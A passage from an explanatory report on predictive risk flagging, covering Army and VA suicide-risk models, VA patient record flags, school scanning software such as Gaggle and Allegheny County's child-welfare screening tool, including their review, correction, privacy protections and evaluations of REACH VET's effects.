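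The 95% figure also doesn't show how many soldiers concealed anything. Someone may truthfully deny suicidal thoughts and become suicidal months later. MDedge's *36% of soldiers who attempt suicide have no mental health diagnosis* describes a study of 9,650 enlisted soldiers with a documented attempt, more than a third of whom had no earlier diagnosis. Some may have hidden an illness, while others may have become ill suddenly or had no mental illness.

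Better evidence of concealment comes from research in which the consequences of an honest answer varied. In one such study, service members were less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts if they knew their answers could lead to a referral to a behavioral health provider. The incentives may reverse when people leave the military. Task & Purpose reports high rates of mental health problems in the exam given then, and defense officials told GAO that hopes of disability benefits and the stress of leaving might partly explain them. Some people may exaggerate at that stage, but others may finally feel free to answer honestly.

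### How fear of records can make them less useful

Soldiers can still conceal problems when a model uses administrative records instead of asking them questions, because many of those records are created when soldiers seek care. If they come to see a record as a threat to their careers, they can stay away from the clinic, which leaves them untreated and deprives the model of the information needed to identify them.

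Mental health records are particularly vulnerable to this. Paine and colleagues built a newer model from 1,932,243 assessments of 668,684 soldiers to predict suicide attempts and deaths over 24 months. Psychiatric history was the most important type of predictor for both. Soldiers can't hide their age, rank or a recent demotion from the Army, but they can often avoid getting a diagnosis, which makes the most informative records among the easiest to prevent.

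Soldiers can also get treatment where the Army is less likely to see it. In RAND's survey, 42.7% said they would seek care outside the military health system. A Task & Purpose article describes service members doing so extensively, partly because they fear reprisals from their commands. These soldiers may get good care, but their military records will make them look healthier than they are.

The Army might not notice that its model has become less accurate. Suppose 100 soldiers will attempt suicide and the model would flag 70 of them. Ten of the 70 then start avoiding military clinics, so their scores fall below the threshold and the model flags only 60. If those ten survive their attempts and get treatment elsewhere, the attempts may never reach Army records either. The Army would then count 90 attempts and calculate that the model had flagged 67% of them, when the true figure was 60%. Retraining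 the model would not fix this, because the warning signs and the outcomes would be missing from the data. Deaths are much harder to miss, but they are too rare to reveal the problem quickly.

Naifeh and colleagues developed their model with data from years before the Army used such scores to recruit soldiers for SAFEGUARD, so fear of being flagged by a model was not among soldiers' reasons for avoiding clinics. There appears to be no evidence yet that soldiers have avoided care because of a risk model, and soldiers who have never heard of the model can't react to it. They would be more likely to avoid care if the program became well known and they believed that it harmed careers.

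Michael Schoenbaum, an adviser at the National Institute of Mental Health and a scientist on the Army's suicide research project, warned of this in 2015. Government Executive's *How the Army is Unlocking Soldier Suicide* reported that the project could identify almost 5,000 soldiers, about 1% of the active-duty Army, who might account for up to a quarter of its suicides. With about 150 suicides expected in a year, that is at most about 38 of those soldiers, so more than 99% would be false positives. Roy Wallace, a senior Army personnel official, called this a "moral dilemma".

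The article discussed a hypothetical case in which a shrinking Army used the scores to choose whom to discharge. Schoenbaum considered this unethical and thought it would probably make things worse for everyone. He expected soldiers to work out which factors raised a score and try to avoid them, so punitive use would "drive the problem underground".

If the Army discharged its highest-risk soldiers, its suicide rate might fall even if no lives were saved, because any later suicides would count as veteran deaths. Government Executive cited research in which veterans forced out for misconduct or similar problems were twice as likely to die by suicide. They also lost access to psychiatric care that other veterans could get.

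### How early care might protect a career

Most people who get mental health care keep their careers, which is the best reply to these worries. In the Air Force study, 76% of patients were not discharged. Even if treatment had caused the whole difference in discharge rates between patients and other airmen, about nine in ten patients would have had the same outcome without it. Many service members probably overestimate the danger. But a 2022 analysis quoted by Nieberg (2024), in *Troops are skipping mental health treatment over privacy fears, report finds*, was too strong in concluding that "for the vast majority of treatment-seekers, there is no risk", since nobody can tell in advance who will be in the minority.

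People who refer themselves to a clinic also seem to receive fewer career-affecting recommendations than those whose superiors encourage or order them to go. The three earlier studies of recommendations found this pattern. Among the Marines, 6 of the 19 who referred themselves received such a recommendation, compared with 11 of the 19 others, though this difference could be due to chance.

Military health officials use such findings to encourage early treatment. In *Good mental health critical to readiness*, an article from the Air Force Surgeon General's public affairs office, Holstein says most problems improve quickly with the right care and don't harm the person's career. But people who refer themselves may do better because they are less ill. A commander is more likely to order an evaluation after something has already gone wrong at work.

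A model's flag doesn't fit neatly into these categories. If a clinician calls a soldier who then chooses to come in, the visit resembles a self-referral, except that the soldier didn't start it. If a commander sees worrying records and orders an evaluation, the soldier is referred through the route that produces the most career-affecting recommendations.

An early flag might save a soldier's career by getting them outpatient help before a crisis puts them in the hospital. So many soldiers leave the military after a hospital stay that preventing one could outweigh a modest career risk from treatment. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that outpatient help prevents crises, and it applies only to soldiers who were heading for one. Other soldiers take on the career risk without that benefit.

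Some people want to leave the military, and a medical discharge can bring disability pay, so discharge isn't always a harm. Ghahramanlou-Holloway and colleagues argue that separation can be best for both the service member and the military when the person's condition makes military life a constant hardship. A soldier might agree, especially if they had a say in the decision.

### Protections for people who seek help

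The military's main protection for people who seek care is a rule that, in most cases, stops clinicians from telling commanders about voluntary treatment. A 2023 revision weakened part of it. The 2011 version let commanders pass on information only to people "with a specific need to know", but the new version dropped that clause and doesn't specify whom a commander may tell, according to Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues also found little monitoring of what commanders do with the information, and no good evidence on how well the confidentiality rules work.

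Congress tried another approach with the Brandon Act, part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2022. The act is named after Brandon Caserta, a sailor who died by suicide in 2018 after a supervisor bullied him and he could not find mental health help. According to the Military Health System's *Brandon Act*, service members can start their own referral for an evaluation through a commander or anyone at grade E-5 (a sergeant in the Army) or above. The supervisor must make the referral as soon as practical, and the service member can attend appointments during duty hours.

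The act is most useful to service members whose units would otherwise ignore a request for help or refuse time off. It does less for those who are afraid of their unit finding out, because they have to tell a supervisor. Service members could already refer themselves without involving their command. Nieberg reported that RAND's researchers said it "remains unclear" how the act preserves privacy or improves on the existing protections.

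Caserta's family says many service members still don't know about their right under the act and wants annual training to cover it, according to Uncrowned Armory, a military news website. The act protects people who ask for help, but a model flags soldiers who haven't asked. The act also doesn't address what a commander may do with a model's score or the records behind it.

Other government actions have made reassurance harder to believe. A January 2025 executive order, aimed mainly at transgender troops, listed "suicidality" and "prior psychiatric hospitalization" among conditions incompatible with active duty. A Defense Department official told Task & Purpose that policy had not changed at that time (*If common mental health issues are labeled 'incompatible' with service*). But Stephen Xenakis, a psychiatrist and retired Army general, expected the wording to add to stigma and push people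 to hide their problems. A soldier who has read the order could reasonably wonder what the Army would do with an estimate of their suicide risk.

The Army has also relaxed a safeguard for soldiers it discharges. *The Army is putting mental health back in the closet*, a newsletter post by fpwellman, quotes a memo announcing a 12-month waiver of mental status evaluations before some discharges, including those for misconduct or poor performance. The memo made exceptions for certain soldiers and left other health assessments in place. Misconduct can be a sign of illness, and an evaluation before discharge gives a clinician a chance to notice it. Without one, a soldier might lose a career and access to care over behavior that treatment could have changed.

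RAND suggests giving help-seekers stronger protection by having clinicians tell commanders only about limits on a soldier's duties. A commander would learn that a soldier can't deploy for eight weeks, for example, but not the diagnosis or the treatment. Wong and colleagues propose testing whether greater confidentiality leads more people to seek care without harming the mission.

The Army could apply the same limit to flags, which would remove one reason to avoid the clinic. Some commanders would still guess why a soldier's duties had changed, especially in a small unit.

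## Reviewing, correcting and removing a flag

Telling commanders less would limit the harm a flag can do, but some flags are wrong and others go out of date. Someone needs to check a flag before acting on it, respond no more forcefully than the evidence justifies, and remove the flag once the reason for it has passed. The flagged person needs a way to see the record and dispute it, and corrections have to reach every copy. VA has written rules for much of this, but they cover warnings that staff place on a patient's record, which differ from REACH VET's scores.

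### How VA staff place a flag

A patient record flag is a warning that appears when a VA employee opens a patient's electronic health record. VA first used these flags to warn staff about patients who might be violent. It now has three national types, according to *Managing Risk and Care* (2025): one for disruptive or threatening behavior, one for high suicide risk, and one for patients who have gone missing or might wander off. VA had about 20,000 active flags in November 2025.

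Directive 1166, a 2023 Department of Veterans Affairs policy, sets a two-part test for all patient record flags. Staff must need the information in the first moments of dealing with the patient, and the danger to the patient or others must outweigh the loss of privacy. This excludes many true and medically important facts. The department's *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019), which reprints the 2010 policy that Directive 1166 replaced, gives HIV status as an example, because it poses no immediate danger to anyone. The 2010 policy also banned flags for law enforcement purposes, such as marking patients with outstanding warrants, and did not allow clinics to turn someone away just because of a flag.

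A suicide prevention coordinator at each hospital decides on suicide flags, usually after a specific event. Staff who record new suicidal behavior ask the coordinator to consider a flag. VA staff activated 47,015 suicide flags between 2014 and 2016. About 40% followed a documented suicide attempt in the previous 30 days, and about 40% followed a psychiatric admission.

A committee decides whether to place a behavioral flag. Under the 2010 policy, a senior clinician led it, and its members included VA police, a patient advocate and a union safety representative. They had to consider the patient's history and current problems, whether poor staffing or training had contributed, and anything that lowered the risk, such as many visits without incident. An upset employee's demand for a flag was not enough. The committee could place one only if it concluded that the flag itself would probably reduce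 the risk of violence. REACH VET's model doesn't predict whether flagging a patient will help.

| | Suicide flag | Behavioral flag | REACH VET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Suicide prevention coordinator | Committee | Model selects the top 0.1%; a clinician decides how to respond |
| Usual basis | Recent suicidal behavior or a clinician's concern | Reported incidents and a threat assessment | Statistical patterns in health records |
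| Who sees it | Staff who open the patient's record | Staff who open the patient's record | Mainly the coordinator and the treating clinician |
| How long it lasts | Until staff remove it, with a review at least every 90 days | Until staff remove it, with a review at least every two years | One month, unless the model selects the veteran again |

Suicide flags set by human judgment are still imprecise predictors of death. In the year after activation, flagged veterans died by suicide at a rate of 682 per 100,000, or about 0.056% in an average 30 days, compared with 0.054% for veterans flagged by the original REACH VET model. This comparison is rough because the two groups come from different years and the first weeks after a flag are probably more dangerous than the yearly average suggests. The advantage of a coordinator's flag is that it normally refers to an event, which the veteran can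 confirm or deny.

### Who sees a flag and how long it lasts

Many more people see a patient record flag than a REACH VET score. The 2010 policy recommended access for employees likely to meet the patient first, such as receptionists, pharmacists, VA police, billing staff and travel clerks. National flags also appear at every VA facility where the patient is registered. VA acknowledged in the policy that a flag stigmatizes patients and reveals private information to people who may not need it.

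Wide access makes sense when a patient might be violent, since a receptionist could be the person attacked. A billing clerk seems less able to help someone at risk of suicide. VA could limit the suicide flag to staff who treat patients, answer their calls or schedule their appointments. Schedulers should probably see it, because one who didn't know about the flag could cancel an appointment when the patient needed care.

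Flags also have to be rare, or staff will stop noticing them. Penn LDI researchers found behavioral flags on only 0.3% of patients in hospital emergency departments outside the VA.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-MH HRS PATIENT RECORD FLAG Install Guide* (2021) calls for a review of each suicide flag at least every 90 days and requires coordinators to give a clinical reason for removing one. Behavioral flags need a review at least every two years. The 2010 policy required the system to generate a reminder 60 days before that deadline and allowed patients to ask for an earlier review.

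A review date is weaker than an expiry date, because the flag stays if nobody does the review. A hospital can use VA's software to list overdue reviews. But VA has no central data on how often staff remove flags, so it can't say how many last longer than they should.

Automatic expiry would suit behavioral flags fairly well. If a committee can't confirm within two years that a patient is still dangerous, the patient has a good claim to have the flag removed. Expiry is riskier for suicide flags because they also bring care. VA requires four mental health appointments in the first 30 days and at least one a month after that, and a missed review deadline shouldn't end those appointments.

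People can also remain at high risk after a flag is removed. In the year after staff removed a suicide flag, veterans died by suicide at a rate of 408 per 100,000. After adjustment for age, sex and race, their risk was about 12 times that of VA patients with no flag. VA now mails these veterans supportive letters every month for at least a year. This sensibly separates the help from the warning, since veterans keep some contact with VA after the flag is removed.

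The Army's toolkit, with its ten-year timeline, can show a commander a suicide attempt long after the crisis has passed.

### How a veteran can challenge a flag

A veteran who disagrees with a flag can write to the hospital's privacy officer and ask for an amendment. A Veterans Health Administration privacy notice lists the grounds as information that is incomplete, inaccurate, untimely or unrelated to the veteran's care. If VA refuses, the veteran can appeal or add a statement of disagreement to the record. But the statement doesn't remove the flag, and a receptionist who sees the flag may never open the statement.

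These grounds suit records of events better than predictions. A veteran might prove that someone else made a threat, but it's hard to call a REACH VET score inaccurate if the model calculated it correctly from accurate records. The veteran can correct a mistaken diagnosis and wait for the next month's score. VA could also let veterans object that their records are accurate but misleading, for example because all their emergency visits were for kidney stones. A clinician could then record the explanation and stop further calls about the score.

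None of this helps a veteran who doesn't know about the flag. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026) concerns a patient of the VA health care system in Marion, Illinois, who died in spring 2024. Staff had placed a suicide flag in spring 2022, removed it in early 2023, placed it again that summer and removed it in early 2024. VA already required staff to tell patients about new flags. From November 2023, Directive 1166 also required coordinators to tell patients when a flag was removed and that they could request an amendment.

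The inspectors found no record that anyone told the patient about either flag or the final removal. The Marion system had no procedure for notifying patients until March 2025, when it began sending letters because of the inspectors' questions.

The patient would still have noticed the effects. Suicide prevention staff phoned regularly while the flag was active, often during working hours, even though the patient had asked for calls after 4 p.m. Contact then dropped sharply in early 2024. The coordinator did not write the required note about removing the flag, so the patient's other clinicians received no alert either. The inspectors thought the lack of explanation might have discouraged the patient from engaging fully with staff. It's impossible to know whether better notice would have changed the outcome.

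A right to contest a flag usually means a right to ask for its removal, but this patient might have wanted to keep the flag, or at least the calls. Without notice, the patient could not ask the hospital to remove the flag or to keep it. Patients who don't know about their flags also won't ask for corrections, and hospital managers may mistake the lack of complaints for a sign that the flags are accurate.

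### Copies outside the medical record

Even a successful challenge may not correct or remove every copy of a flag. VA runs community counseling sites called Vet Centers, which keep their own records and don't share them with VA hospitals unless the veteran signs a release. But Vet Centers do receive information about hospital flags. In May 2020, they began using an online list of clients who had a suicide flag at a VA hospital, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of North Atlantic District 1 Vet Center Operations* (2026). They added REACH VET data in June 2021. A veteran who chose a Vet Center for its confidentiality might be surprised that its staff could see a risk flag from the hospital.

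The list could help a counselor who would otherwise not know about a client's danger, but VA has struggled to maintain it. In an earlier inspection, the VA Office of Inspector General (2024) could not review the list because it contained duplicates, errors and gaps. The 2026 inspection found that the application that staff used to record follow-up had not worked since June 2025. Guidance on handling the names on the list was also unclear. VA planned to build a replacement into the Vet Centers' record system, but the inspectors still considered the problem unresolved in August 2026.

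If a copy of the flag list is out of date, a counselor may pursue a veteran whose flag ended months ago and overlook one whose flag began yesterday. Within the hospital system, VA's software sends changes in a national flag to every facility that treats the patient, and staff can check for failed transmissions. Any separate list needs the same kind of link, with each entry showing the date the system last checked it against the original.

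Inspectors needed old records to reconstruct the Marion case, so deleting flags completely has a drawback. An institution could remove an expired flag from everyday view and keep it in an archive that only auditors can open. It would also have to keep the old flag out of new models. If a model treats past flags, or the calls they led to, as signs of risk, one mistake could raise someone's scores for years.

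### Software that scans students' school accounts

Outside VA, some flags can lead to an investigation as well as an offer of help. Companies such as Gaggle sell software that scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems, and alerts school officials. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrollment, were flagged in one year. At an arts school there, the share was about one in four. These figures come from a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation, republished by Value the Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*.

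The companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the best evidence comes from school records. Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 caused by homework. The remaining alerts didn't necessarily involve students in danger, since an alert might be worth a conversation without pointing to a serious risk. The records also can't show how many students in danger the software missed.

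Some false alarms end when an official reads the text, but others affect the student first. In Lawrence, the principal's office called in students from a photography class because the software had supposedly detected nudity. WUSF (2025) reported that after an alert in Tennessee, a court confined a girl to her home for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the system properly and that he wished it had treated the episode as a "teachable moment".

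According to Futurism, Gaggle flagged about 500 students in Polk County, Florida, over four years, and authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalized at least 72 of them, about one in seven. Some of those students may have needed urgent protection, but the total doesn't show how many.

Educators say the alerts have saved lives, and there's no reason to doubt that some students got help sooner. A counselor in Vancouver also valued minor alerts because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. But a student who gets called in over a short story may learn to stop writing honestly. There is little public data on the benefits or the lasting harms.

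Schools were still using such software in 2025, when students in Lawrence sued their district in federal court. They argued that scanning everyone's work without suspicion of wrongdoing was a "drag-net" search, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district's leaders declined to comment.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores children when someone reports a concern about them to the county. Call screeners and their supervisors see the score and decide whether to investigate the family. The county has used the tool since August 2016 and described it as still in use in October 2026.

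State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the tool does not affect those decisions. It applies to less urgent reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or drug use by a parent, which screeners may dismiss. These make up about four-fifths of all reports.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. An earlier paper from the department (2024) defines it more precisely as the estimated probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal depends on how caseworkers and judges act as well as on what happens to the child. A child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and an investigation prompted by the score can make removal more likely.

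In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), Stanford researchers compared about 20,000 children reported after October 2019 with about 31,000 reported before the county had the tool. The chance of an investigation rose by only two percentage points overall, but screeners became less likely to investigate low-scoring children and much more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. Removals from home within six months fell. New reports also fell for most groups of children, but not for those with the highest scores.

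The tool may not account for all of the improvement, because the county changed other policies at the same time and the later period included the first year of the pandemic. The researchers used reports of abuse, which the tool doesn't affect, as a comparison. Removals fell less in that group and new reports rose, which supports the idea that the tool or the policies around it helped.

The summary doesn't give a false-alarm rate for high scores. Its figures imply that the county opened a case for services after about 32% of investigations, down from about 40%. So roughly two-thirds of the time, a family went through an investigation and the county then saw no need for continuing services. This doesn't mean two-thirds of the scores were wrong, because screeners also investigate some low-scoring families, and case openings fell by a similar proportion after reports of abuse.

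An earlier evaluation shows how hard it is to define a correct decision. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By that standard, investigating a family that then accepted services it didn't need would count as accurate, and so would not investigating the case of a neglected child whom nobody reported again.

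Findings on racial disparities also differ. A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The Stanford researchers found that gaps between Black and white children had narrowed since the county introduced the tool, although only the reduction in case openings was statistically significant. A randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado found that it halved the racial gap in investigations.

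Both sides could be right, because a tool can score Black families higher on average and still reduce a racial gap if screeners treated families even more unequally without it. It remains unclear whether the county should compare the tool with its own past practice or with a fairer system it could build. The first comparison supports keeping the tool, but it does little to help a family whose high score reflects a disability.

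The county's page doesn't explain how a family could see or challenge its score. Parents will know that a caseworker visited, but they may not know that a score contributed to the decision to send one. They could dispute the original allegation and leave a mistake in the data uncorrected.

### When human review catches mistakes

VA, the schools and Allegheny County rely on a person to check the software's output. Review works best when that person has information the software lacks. A teacher can recognize a homework assignment, and a clinician may know that a veteran's crisis has passed. The Lawrence officials dismissed hundreds of alerts because they could read what students had written and see that nothing was wrong.

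It also matters whether someone reviews a flag before acting on it. According to Nextgov, Evan Carey, who was leading VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told Congress that after a tool flags a veteran, a VA employee either contacts the veteran or first decides whether contact is necessary. An employee who simply calls is reviewing the flag during the call. That's acceptable when the worst likely result is an awkward conversation, but a flag that could lead to a police visit has to be checked before the police are sent.

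Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with a flag. Futurism reports that laws in states such as Tennessee and Florida require schools to inform police when students hint at violence in any form, so a principal who recognizes a joke may still have to report it. A school can treat the incident as Patterson's "teachable moment" only if it can choose how to respond.

Liability can discourage reviewers from removing a flag even when they are free to do so. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide*, inspectors criticized a coordinator in San Diego for removing a patient's suicide flag without contacting the patient or consulting the treatment team. The criticism was fair, but inspectors are unlikely to investigate a coordinator who leaves an unnecessary flag in place for a year, so keeping every flag may be safest for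 the coordinator. The same pressure could lead a call screener to investigate a high-scoring family despite doubts about the report, because ignoring the score would look damning if a tragedy followed.

An institution could reduce this pressure by having two people share the decision and by judging them on whether they followed a sound process. It should also audit for flags that stayed too long, because reviewers who face consequences only for removing a flag wrongly will learn to fear only that mistake.

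Heavy workloads can make review a formality. Lawrence received about four alerts a day. That may be manageable if most take a minute to read, but not if each requires a meeting with a student. Supervisors also need time. In the Vet Center district that VA's inspectors examined, 19 center directors' posts became vacant within a year, and senior managers were covering for absent colleagues in other areas. The inspectors concluded that this limited effective oversight.

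Reviewers can also introduce errors. In *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, Foltz, Badolato and colleagues studied patients in a pediatric emergency department. Among those with a history of violence but no other recorded sign of aggression risk, staff labeled 32.4% of Black patients and 10.7% of white patients as high risk. The white group had only 28 patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both groups had similar answers on the evaluation form. Human review could bring back a bias that a model's developers had worked to remove.

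Reviewers should therefore have to give stronger reasons for more serious actions. An unread alert justifies reading the text. If the text is worrying, a counselor can talk to the student, and a credible, specific threat may justify calling the police. Allegheny's screeners can offer services or a referral instead of opening an investigation. That is usually the better first step when the evidence is little more than a high score, provided the family can decline without being penalized for it.

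## Whether flagging has helped the people flagged

Even a correct flag is useful only if the care that follows it helps. In their two main evaluations of REACH VET, VA researchers found that flagged veterans got somewhat more care and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but they found no reduction in deaths.

### How the 2021 evaluation worked

A simple before-and-after comparison would make the program look more effective than it is. A suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission can push a veteran into the top 0.1%, so people tend to enter the group during or just after a crisis. Many would do better over the next six months even if nobody called them, an effect known as regression to the mean.

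In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, John McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this problem using a method called triple differences. They compared four groups totaling 173,313 patients. The first was 40,816 veterans who entered the top 0.1% between March 2017 and December 2018, when the program was running. The second was 48,779 veterans who ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3% and were not flagged. To find the other two groups, the researchers ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. They identified 36,604 patients the model would have flagged and 47,114 who ranked just below them.

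For each group, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt from the six months before entry to the six months after.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015, before the program | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| 2017–2018, during the program | −10 | −4 | −6 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Among flagged veterans, the share with a documented attempt fell by 10 points after the flag.
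2. Similar veterans in 2014 and 2015 improved by 7 points with no program, which leaves 3 points to explain.
3. Patients just below the threshold also improved by 1 point more in the later period than in the earlier one, although the program didn't flag them. Other changes at VA probably account for that point, so 2 points remain.

The estimate is (−10 + 4) − (−7 + 3) = −2. In the researchers' regression, it corresponds to the interaction of three yes-or-no variables: whether the record comes from after entry, whether the program was running, and whether the patient was in the top 0.1%.

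The method assumes that, without the program, the last column of the table would have been the same in both periods. McCarthy's team checked this against trends in the two years before patients entered the groups. For every outcome except those about appointments, they found trends that the method had not fully removed. These trends were close to zero, but an effect of 2 points is also small, so the trends might explain part of it.

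The team also counted every flagged veteran, whether or not anyone reached them. VA staff reached about 32% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 61% in December 2018. The results therefore describe the average effect of being flagged, and a call may have done more for the veterans who answered it. According to slides by McCarthy, staff were reaching about 88% by September 2021, so the evaluation covers a weaker version of the program than the one VA later ran.

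### More care and fewer recorded attempts

The next table gives the estimated effects of being flagged over six months, before and after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

| Outcome | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per veteran | +0.39 | +0.31 |
| Share of scheduled appointments missed | −1 point | −1 point |
| Psychiatric admissions per veteran | −0.06 | −0.08 |
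| Days with an emergency visit per veteran | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| New safety plan, among veterans without a recent one | +3.6 points | +7.7 points |
| Any documented suicide attempt | −2 points | −5 points |

Most of these changes are modest. After adjustment, 100 flagged veterans together completed about 31 more appointments in six months and had eight fewer psychiatric admissions. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change. More veterans got a first safety plan, a written list of ways to cope and people to contact in a crisis. But the researchers found no increase, after adjustment, in the number of veterans with a documented plan when they included those who already had one.

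The estimated probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by five percentage points, though people often describe this as a 5% reduction. Suppose 20 of every 100 flagged veterans would otherwise have had a documented attempt. A drop of five percentage points would lower that to 15, while a relative reduction of 5% would lower it only to 19. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* gives the result as "a 5% reduction in documented suicide attempts", which most readers would take to be relative.

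However, the five-point figure may be too high. Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the effect, which is odd because the groups differed little in either. The adjustment also doubled the estimate for new safety plans. One possible reason is that the adjusted models are nonlinear, so an effect's size in percentage points depends on the age and sex for which the researchers calculate it. A cautious reading is that 20 to 50 fewer veterans per 1,000 flagged had a documented attempt.

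VA can only count the attempts it learns about, a problem that death certificates mostly avoid. McCarthy's team pointed out that clinicians who pay closer attention to a veteran will probably hear about more attempts, in which case the true reduction was larger than the records show. But if some veterans responded to the call by telling VA less or going elsewhere for care, the records would show a reduction that did not happen.

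### Deaths over two years

Because everyone was alive when they entered the study, the researchers compared later deaths across the four groups rather than deaths before and after a flag. During the program, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 60 of 38,515 just below the threshold (0.16%). In the earlier period, the shares were 0.25% and 0.18%. A successful program should have narrowed the gap, but it grew slightly, by an amount well within the range of chance.

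*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the comparison to veterans flagged up to June 2021 and followed some of them for 24 months. It used 266,246 observations and reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly deaths occur in two groups.

| Follow-up | Suicide deaths in all groups | Top 0.1% compared with those just below, before the program | The same, during the program | Ratio of the two (95% confidence interval) |
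|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) |
| 24 months | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |

Before the program, patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide over six months at 1.40 times the rate of those just below them. During the program, the ratio was 1.65. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.18. A result below 1 would suggest that the program saved lives, and a result above 1 would suggest that it did harm.

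A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. All three intervals include 1, which means no effect, so the study doesn't show either benefit or harm. At 24 months, the interval runs from a 32% fall in the suicide rate to a 24% rise. The largest fall in the 12-month interval is 6%, which on its own would count against even a 10% benefit. But the two analyses include many of the same people, and their estimates change too much with the length of follow-up to be a good basis for ruling out a small effect.

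The width of an interval also shows how large an effect the study could have detected. For the 12-month result, the standard error on the logarithmic scale is

(ln 1.67 − ln 0.94)/3.92 ≈ 0.147

An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.41 in this case, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That corresponds to a hazard ratio of e^(−0.41), or about 0.66. The program would therefore have had to prevent about a third of suicides among flagged veterans for the study to be likely to detect the effect.

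Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months. Their 12-month analysis included 247,481 patients. VA flagged about 22,000 new veterans a year between 2017 and 2021. At that rate, if flagged veterans had to make up a quarter of the 1.4 million, VA would need about 16 years to flag enough of them.

Deaths from all causes are much more common, so the estimates are more precise. At 12 months the hazard ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.13. For external causes, such as accidents, it was 1.07 (0.91 to 1.27). These figures show no sign of the wider benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths, that Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention.

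### Why deaths did not measurably fall

Low statistical power alone could explain the result. In the trials that Ross and colleagues used for their cost estimates, follow-up calls reduced suicide attempts by 17%. If REACH VET's calls reduced deaths by the same proportion and reached 61% of flagged veterans, deaths among all flagged veterans would fall by about 10%. Neither evaluation was likely to detect a reduction of that size, though it would be worthwhile.

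A fall in attempts is also compatible with no measurable fall in deaths. Among veterans flagged in 2018 who attempted suicide or died by it within a month, about one in 100 died. If the attempts that the program prevented would have been fatal at the same rate, preventing 20 to 50 attempts per 1,000 veterans would prevent 0.2 to 0.5 deaths. About 2.8 per 1,000 flagged veterans died by suicide within six months during the program, so this would be a reduction of roughly 7% to 15%, which is again too small for these studies to detect.

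Dent and colleagues suggest that REACH VET may help people who attempt suicide more than people who die by it. Those who die tend to be older, are more often male and have more physical illness than those who survive an attempt, so the researchers wonder whether the program is less effective for some groups, such as men. This is plausible, but 92% of the patients in their data were men, so a program that did little for men would do little for nearly everyone it flagged. Testing the idea would mean splitting an already small number of deaths into groups by age and sex.

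REACH VET may also select the wrong people. Harris and colleagues found that the model misses nearly all suicide deaths. That limits how far the program can lower the total, but it doesn't explain why the flagged veterans were no less likely to die. Selection could explain this if the people at highest risk were the hardest to help, or if an extra call added little because most of them were already in treatment.

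A rough check supports Kessler's claim that VA could reach three times as many of the veterans who die by suicide if it focused on those recently hospitalized. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study he led, reports that about 1% of VA patients have a psychiatric hospital stay each year and that they account for nearly 12% of VA suicides over the following 12 months. The 20% of discharges with the highest predicted risk, about 20,000 a year, precede 55% to 66% of the deaths in that group, or about 7% to 8% of all VA suicides. That is roughly three times the 2% to 3% that Kessler gave Government Executive for REACH VET, which flags a similar number of new veterans each year.

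Kessler also said this would take no more money or effort, which is doubtful if VA offers these veterans intensive case management instead of a phone call. About 88% of VA suicides would still fall outside the group. Reaching three times as many people would save three times as many lives only if the program works equally well for them.

Nassif and colleagues, who include Kessler, suggest that the response to a flag may also be too general. VA recommended measures such as safety planning but didn't require them, partly because there was little evidence about what helps people whose risk is only statistical. They expect SAFEGUARD's separate models, each tied to one program, to have two advantages. A model for a narrower group can use more detailed predictors, and supervisors can train staff in one intervention and check that they deliver it properly.

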